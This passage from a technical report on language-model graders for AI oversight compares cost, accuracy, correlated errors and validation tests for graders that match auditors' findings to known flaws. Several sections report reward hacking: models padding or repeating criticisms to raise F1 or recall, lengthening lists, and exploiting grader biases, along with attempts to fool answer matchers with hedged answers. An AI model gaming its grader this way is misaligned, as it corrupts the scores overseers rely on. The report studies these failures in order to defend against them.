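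| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

On BioTAQ, splitting the work helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, but only Haiku's improvement is large compared with the uncertainty. On TwistDNA, splitting hurt all five models. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble with many criteria in one prompt, which fits the BioTAQ results but not the TwistDNA ones.

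Their headline result, that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing these models with weaker ones that also received the whole rubric in one call. It therefore mostly reflects the choice of model and doesn't measure the effect of splitting.

Splitting may help more with longer lists. The split design's error on BioTAQ fell as the checklists grew, but each length from 17 to 22 items had only one question. All five models are also old, and a current model may handle a long checklist in one call better than they did.

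### Why rubrics may be easier than lists

A rubric criterion is a question about one text, such as "does the answer mention a side effect?". The model can answer it without considering the other criteria, and one sentence can satisfy two of them, so no matching step is needed. Extra statements usually don't lower the score unless a criterion forbids them.

A grader matching two lists must also follow the one-to-one rule and account for every unmatched finding. Authors usually write criteria to be distinct and easy to check, but an auditor's findings can be vague and overlap.

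A whole-rubric prompt could therefore work well even if a whole-list prompt doesn't. This would reconcile the rubric results with Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's poor results from whole-list grading. RadMatch's comparison is closer to list grading because both reports contain many findings. However, the single call had to return only the total number of errors, so a missed error and an invented one cancel out.

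### Cheaper models for judging pairs

The model that judges pairs doesn't have to be a full language model. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two *decision models*, which choose among fixed answers and return a probability for each, without writing any text. These were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which is built on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters.

Jev made 5,003 judgments for $0.063 in 29 seconds. The three language models, given one criterion per call, cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 14 to 105 minutes. On RiceChem, Jev was right 81.0% of the time and the Decider 80.3%, compared with 76.1% to 79.2% for the language models. On HealthBench, Gemini was best at 79.6%, followed by Jev at 77.1%. In 27 comparisons across nine datasets and three language models, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four.

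This makes decision models promising for the third step of a hybrid grader. Unlike an embedding model, a decision model reads the criterion and the answer together, and an evaluator can write instructions for it. But Rao and Callison-Burch tested decision models on rubric criteria, not pairs of list items, so an evaluator should check a decision model on labelled pairs before using it.

A *cascade* uses the cheap model for every judgment, then sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Jev as the first stage, cascades that matched the most accurate language model cost 6.6% as much on RiceChem and 15.6% as much on HealthBench. Cascades saved money more reliably than they improved accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch set the confidence threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other. In that test, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single model by more than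 1.5 points on average, partly because the models often make the same mistakes.

### What each design costs

Suppose a developer has 20 known flaws and an auditor reports 30 findings. The dollar amounts below are rough estimates from Rao and Callison-Burch's average cost per call:

| Design | Model runs | Cost with GPT-5.6 Luna | Cost with Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every pair | 600 calls | $0.22 | $2.47 |
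| Shortlist three findings per flaw | 50 embeddings and 60 calls | $0.02 | $0.25 |
| Compare whole lists | 1 call | about $0.004 | about $0.05 |
| Use embeddings only | 50 embeddings | almost nothing | almost nothing |

The first two rows are probably too high, because the prompts in that study averaged about 2,400 tokens and a pair of short findings needs far fewer. The whole-list estimate is the least certain. It is the cost of a whole-rubric call, which covered about five criteria on average, multiplied by four for 20 flaws.

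The number of calls can be a poor guide to cost. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many calls as judging whole rubrics, but cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna or Gemini and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek. Much of the cost was for text the models wrote, including their reasoning, and both layouts required a verdict and an explanation for each criterion. Some providers also charge less for instructions that many calls share.

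List grading won't see as large a reduction. Judging every pair takes 600 verdicts, while a whole-list call has to cover only 50 items. The gap widens as the lists grow. If both double in length, judging every pair takes 2,400 calls, but a three-item shortlist takes only 120.

For a single audit, a shortlist would save about 20 cents with Luna, which is hardly worth the risk of losing a real match. The saving matters more when a developer grades 100,000 reports, for example to train an auditor. Judging every pair would cost about $22,000 with Luna, and a shortlist would save around $20,000 of that.

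A compromise is to show the model one known flaw and all 30 findings in each call. This takes 20 calls, and there is no shortlist that could leave out a correct match. It resembles the layout that worked best for matching database columns, and an assignment algorithm can still enforce the one-to-one rule afterwards. But the findings share a prompt, so an extra finding could again affect how the model judges the others.

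## Choosing and testing a list grader for AI oversight

In AI oversight, list graders compare an auditor's findings with known flaws, check a model's criticisms of an answer against human-written ones, and supply rewards in training. A grading error produces a wrong score, and in training it also changes what the system learns to report.

### What grading errors do

False credit can hide differences between auditing tools. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, an investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Each run ended with ten predictions and succeeded if at least one matched the behaviour. Suppose both figures are exactly right, and a less careful grader wrongly matches 2% of false predictions. If its errors are independent, it will credit $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of the failed runs. The success rates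 then rise to about 47% and 66%, and the gap shrinks from 22.5 points to about 18, because the weaker tool has more failed runs that the grader can wrongly credit.

A missed match makes a real finding look like a mistake. Suppose the auditor adds "discloses other users' addresses", which describes the data leak. F1 should rise from 4/7 (0.57) to 6/8 (0.75), but if the grader doesn't recognise the match, F1 falls to 4/8 (0.50). A developer choosing between auditors might reject the one that found the leak, and an auditor in training would learn to leave such findings out. Real flaws that aren't on the reference list have the same effect. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks their base model already had, so their investigator could report a genuine problem and still fail.

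Using F1 as a reward encourages some guessing even when the grader is perfect. Suppose an auditor has $k$ matches between $m$ findings and $n$ known flaws, and can add a guess that has probability $p$ of earning a new match. The guess raises expected F1 if

$$\frac{2(k+p)}{m+n+1} > \frac{2k}{m+n}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{k}{m+n} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

An auditor with an F1 of 0.57 can expect to raise its score by adding any guess with more than a 29% chance of earning credit. With an F1 of 0.10, the threshold is only 5%. That chance includes credit the grader gives by mistake, so a lenient grader can make wild guesses worthwhile, especially early in training. If the reward is recall, an extra guess never lowers it.

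Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to criticise two answers and pick the better one, with a reward that depended partly on how well the criticisms matched those of human reviewers. When they measured the match by recall, the model learned to write far too many criticisms. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. They then tried F1, along with a second model that predicts the reward, but in long training runs the first model began repeating identical criticisms.

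A model can raise its F1 by repeating a correct item if every copy counts as correct when precision is calculated. Suppose a person wrote two criticisms and the model wrote three, one of which is correct. F1 is 0.40. If the model repeats the correct one three more times, F1 rises to 0.57, which would have been enough to earn the reward, since that required an F1 above 0.5. One-to-one assignment prevents this by giving each item credit only once, and would have lowered F1 to 0.25. Wang and colleagues instead told the grading model to check for repeated arguments first.

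Even so, GPT-5 mini graded critiques more accurately when it compared their main points with a person's list than when it judged them directly. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right 86% of the time with the list and 49% of the time without it.

*AffectGPT-RL* describes a similar problem in a model that learned to name people's emotions. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) used a metric that ignored synonyms, so extra words cost little and might produce a match, and the model wrote long lists of emotion words. The remedy was a length penalty. For $m$ candidate items and a shorter list of $n$ reference items, the paper proposes three versions:

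$$\frac{1}{m-n+1} \qquad \frac{n}{m} \qquad \frac{\log n}{\log m}$$

With 13 findings and three known flaws, these give 0.09, 0.23 and 0.43. None of them depends on whether the extra findings are right. The logarithmic version also can't be used for an audit with one planted behaviour, because it gives zero to every list of two or more findings.

False findings do more damage when a system acts on them. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a judge that had not seen the instructions for a task reported errors in a model's responses, and the model then revised its responses. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. It rose to 87% when the researchers asked for a revision without providing any findings, and to 90% when they provided an accurate list of the failures. A judge without the instructions is an extreme case, but the result shows that revising from a bad list of findings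 can be worse than revising without one.

### Gaming a grader with wording, hedging and length

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) already uses embedding similarity as a reward to train language models in languages that have little training data. A text gets no reward if its cosine $s$ with the reference is at or below a threshold $\tau$, and a reward of $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ if it is above. This rewards good paraphrases, but it could also reward a text that copies the reference's wording and changes its meaning. In the very simple embedding model described earlier, "The model never reveals private data" had a cosine of 0.91 with its opposite. With a threshold of 0.6, the opposite sentence would get a reward of 0.78.

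*CoRe* (2026) trained a system to rewrite video search queries against a relevance model with a mild bias towards overlapping words. The system learned to exploit this bias by adding clauses that named several things the user might want, which raised the scores of videos that people had clicked on more than those of other videos. The reward covered only the beginning of each query, up to a fixed length, so it didn't show that the queries were getting too long. The relevance model handled video as well as text, so this isn't a direct test of text embeddings. An auditor could use the same trick by reporting that a model "makes up references, sources, quotations, facts and figures".

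Language-model graders might instead fall for vague or hedged answers. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, expected this and mostly found the opposite. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 7B answered 3,565 questions from two difficult sets, and four language models compared the answers with reference answers. The researchers tried three ways to raise the scores:

- Long answers had 10 to 15 sentences instead of three or four.
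- Vague answers offered several possibilities when the model was unsure.
- Contradictory answers put the best option first and a wrong one near the end.

All three generally lowered scores. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller question set, a grader that had to answer yes or no rejected the original answer but accepted the vague version on at most 9.4% of questions. When the grader could give partial credit, it scored the vague version higher on 13% to 49% of questions, counting even tiny increases. Khatore and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no grading is harder to game.

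The detailed results are a little less reassuring. With partial credit, Qwen's vague answers to GPQA Diamond scored slightly higher on average than its plain ones in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 0.22 standard deviations. One grader, Gemma 2 2B, also gave much higher scores than the others and accepted every answer in some groups.

The vague answers may have scored lower because fewer of them contained the right answer, not because the grader detected the trick. The prompt for those answers told the model to put fooling the grader ahead of accuracy. Khatore and colleagues also used fixed prompts, whereas a system in training makes many attempts and keeps whatever works. The models in *CoRe* and in Wang and colleagues' study found their exploits this way. Khatore and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks fail, but weak evidence about graders that supply rewards.

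### Graders that make the same mistakes

Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If $N$ graders are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, together they carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges. The formula gives $10/2.89$, or about 3.5, which is the figure they report. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

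*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even stronger overlap in judges' errors, and its best single judge beat the panel's majority vote. An earlier study had found that panels do better than one large judge, but it compared them with the average judge. When errors overlap, the weaker judges add little information, and their main effect is to outvote the best one.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between the systems being graded. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to mark other models' multiple-choice answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the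 problem may get worse.

In list grading, an auditor might misread a model's behaviour and report "refuses harmful requests" when the real flaw is "refuses harmless requests". A grader prone to the same misreading would accept the finding, and a second grader from the same model family would probably accept it too. Kumar and colleagues avoided this risk by scoring revised responses with a program or an answer key. They note that errors shared by the judge giving feedback and the judge scoring the result would otherwise look like improvement.

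A different type of grader won't necessarily make independent errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeated nearly all the errors that Jev, the cheap decision model, made confidently. The researchers couldn't determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unwritten conventions among the human raters. An embedding model's errors might differ more, but it would be useful only if it were also reasonably accurate.

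### How much human labels can correct

An evaluator can use a few human labels to correct an estimate based on many automatic ones. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of 10,000 findings as real. People check 200 of the 10,000 and accept 52%, while the grader accepted 58% of the same 200. The grader's acceptance rate was 6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 54%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proved a limit on how much this helps. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the automatic labels and the true ones. Even with unlimited automatic labels, $n$ human labels are worth at most

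$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels without a grader. If the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, and at least half the time, then $\rho^2$ is at most 1/2. The human labels are then worth at most twice their number, so 200 labels can do the work of no more than 400.

The gain is often smaller. If a model is right 90% of the time and the grader classifies 90% of both its right and its wrong answers correctly, $\rho^2$ is 0.39, and 200 labels combined with the grader are about as informative as 330 labels alone. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no labels, graders more than doubled the effective number of labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

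A grader's scores may need correction even when it has high agreement with people. A grader that agrees with people 85% of the time could be 15 points too generous to one system and 15 points too strict to another. Without further information, it can reliably rank only systems that differ by more than 30 points.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself, and matching findings to a reference list often is. Suppose half of an auditor's findings are real and a grader classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.81, and 200 labels are worth up to about 1,050. But deciding whether an unmatched finding such as "writes overlong answers" is a real flaw means investigating the model, which may be as hard as the audit. For those findings, the factor-of-two limit could easily apply. (The theorem is about averages of yes-or-no labels, such as precision, and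 doesn't directly cover F1.)

### A test with added items

A developer can test a grader by changing a list in ways that have a predictable effect on the score. After the developer adds $k$ findings that match nothing to the auditor's original report, F1 should fall from 4/7 to

$$F_1 = \frac{4}{7+k}$$

and recall should stay at 2/3. The table compares the correct F1 with three possible failures:

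| Findings added | Correct F1 | Grader ignores the additions | Grader invents a match for the data leak | Grader loses one real match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The developer should inspect the matches as well as the F1 score, and test the grader on many lists, adding both unrelated items and close lookalikes. A person should check that the added items match nothing.

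Four more checks use the same material:

1. Shuffle both lists several times. The matches should stay the same. Also run the original order several times, to see how much the results vary by chance.
2. Remove findings. Without "makes up references", F1 should fall to 2/6 (0.33). Without "praises the user too much", it should rise to 4/6 (0.67), because "agrees with whatever the user says" can take its place as the match for flattery.
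3. Remove "reveals private data" from the known flaws. Recall should rise to 1 and F1 to 4/6.
4. Compare the report with the known flaws of a different model, after removing any flaws the two models share. The grader should find almost no matches.

Kumar and colleagues used a language model to match their judge's complaints with errors people had marked. They ran a version of the last check on this matcher by pairing complaints with errors from unrelated texts. It wrongly counted 0 of 298 pairs as matches in a set of news summaries and 3 of 300 in a set of answers based on retrieved passages.

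A grader that passes this check may still be lenient on harder pairs. When Claude Haiku 4.5 regraded the real pairs from the news summaries, it credited 72% to 75% of them, while the original matcher had credited 91% to 96%. Unrelated pairs are easy to reject, so a test also needs pairs on the same topic that differ in meaning.

The choice of matcher can reverse a result. On the answers based on retrieved passages, when a language model did the matching, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. Under a stricter rule, which required overlap with the quoted text, the figures were 95% without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, the judge had quoted a lot of text in its complaints, and the quotations counted as matches under the overlap rule even when the complaint didn't identify the error.

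### Other ways to validate a grader

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from RAND that automatically creates altered test items. Some alterations should change the verdict, such as reversing an answer's meaning. Others shouldn't, such as paraphrasing the answer, adding blank lines, or making it longer without adding content. To test a list grader, an evaluator could change "refuses harmless requests" to "refuses harmful requests" in a matched item and check that the grader no longer matches it.

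None of the four judges tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, was reliable on every benchmark. Average pass rates were 60% to 79% on two sets that mainly needed yes-or-no verdicts, and 37% to 53% on essays scored from 1 to 6. Matching one of six scores exactly is harder than matching a yes-or-no verdict, so this comparison exaggerates the advantage of yes-or-no grading. Most tests used only about ten items. A judge that passes seven of ten could plausibly have a true pass rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

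Regression can separate a grader's consistent bias from random variation. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, model each score as the result of several factors, such as who graded the answer, which model wrote it and how long it is. They use simulated data to show how the method can detect a grader that favours its own model family. For the added-item test, an evaluator could take the flaws that auditors really found and fit

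$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{credit}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 k + \beta_3 Lk$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, $L$ is 1 for a language model and 0 for an embedding model, and $k$ is the number of added findings. If $\beta_3$ is clearly negative, the language model's odds of crediting a real match fall faster as the list grows. This would support the hypothesis about small embedding models, provided that both graders used the same layout.

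Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language-model judges and recommend a minimum protocol:

1. Report agreement with people after correcting for chance.
2. Swap the order of the answers and measure any preference for one position.
3. Repeat the grading at least three times.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
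5. If a judge is very consistent, check it for position bias before calling it reliable.

The correction for chance is especially important for list graders, because most pairs don't match. Suppose 20 known flaws and 30 findings form 600 pairs, of which 15 are real matches. A grader that rejects every pair agrees with people 97.5% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which compares observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance, exposes the problem:

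$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.975-0.975}{1-0.975} = 0$$

The final step is there because a consistent grader can still be biased. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, with a reliability of 0.992, but had the strongest position bias. A list grader that always overlooks the last few findings would look just as consistent. None of the judges had more than a negligible preference for longer answers, but they compared pairs of answers, so this is weak evidence about how a grader treats extra items on a list.

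### Which grader to use

For short names, titles and dates, an evaluator can match identical items with software and give the rest to a small language model, along with the reference list. In Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's hybrid grader, a small model did nearly as well as a large one on such lists. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same for short mathematical answers. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that was given the reference answer had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.97 with the correct verdicts, compared with 0.72 for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters but wasn't given the answer. Not every small model is suitable, as Gemma 2 2B's inflated scores show, so it's worth testing the exact model before using it.

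Comparing abstract findings, such as descriptions of a model's behaviour, requires a language model to judge whether two items mean the same thing, because embedding models too often give high similarity scores to items that share words but not meaning. Asking the language model yes-or-no questions is safer than asking it for ratings on a scale, and an assignment algorithm should pair the items.

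For long lists, a reasonable default is to show a language model one known flaw at a time with all the numbered findings, then have software do the pairing and counting. Similar layouts worked well in the tests with database columns and with about 20 candidate merchants. Much longer lists are untested, so the developer should run the added-item test at the list lengths the grader will be used on. If the grader starts missing real matches as the list grows, judging each pair separately is worth the extra model calls.

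When a high-stakes decision, such as whether to release a model, depends on the grader's work, people should check that work, starting with the items it left unmatched. Those may be real flaws or missed matches. In the merchant test, two language models were wrong far more often when they agreed that nothing matched than when they agreed on a match. People should also check a random sample of the accepted matches, which would reveal mistakes that both graders share. If an auditor was trained against one grader, a different grader or a person should do the final evaluation, since the auditor may have learned to exploit the first grader's errors.
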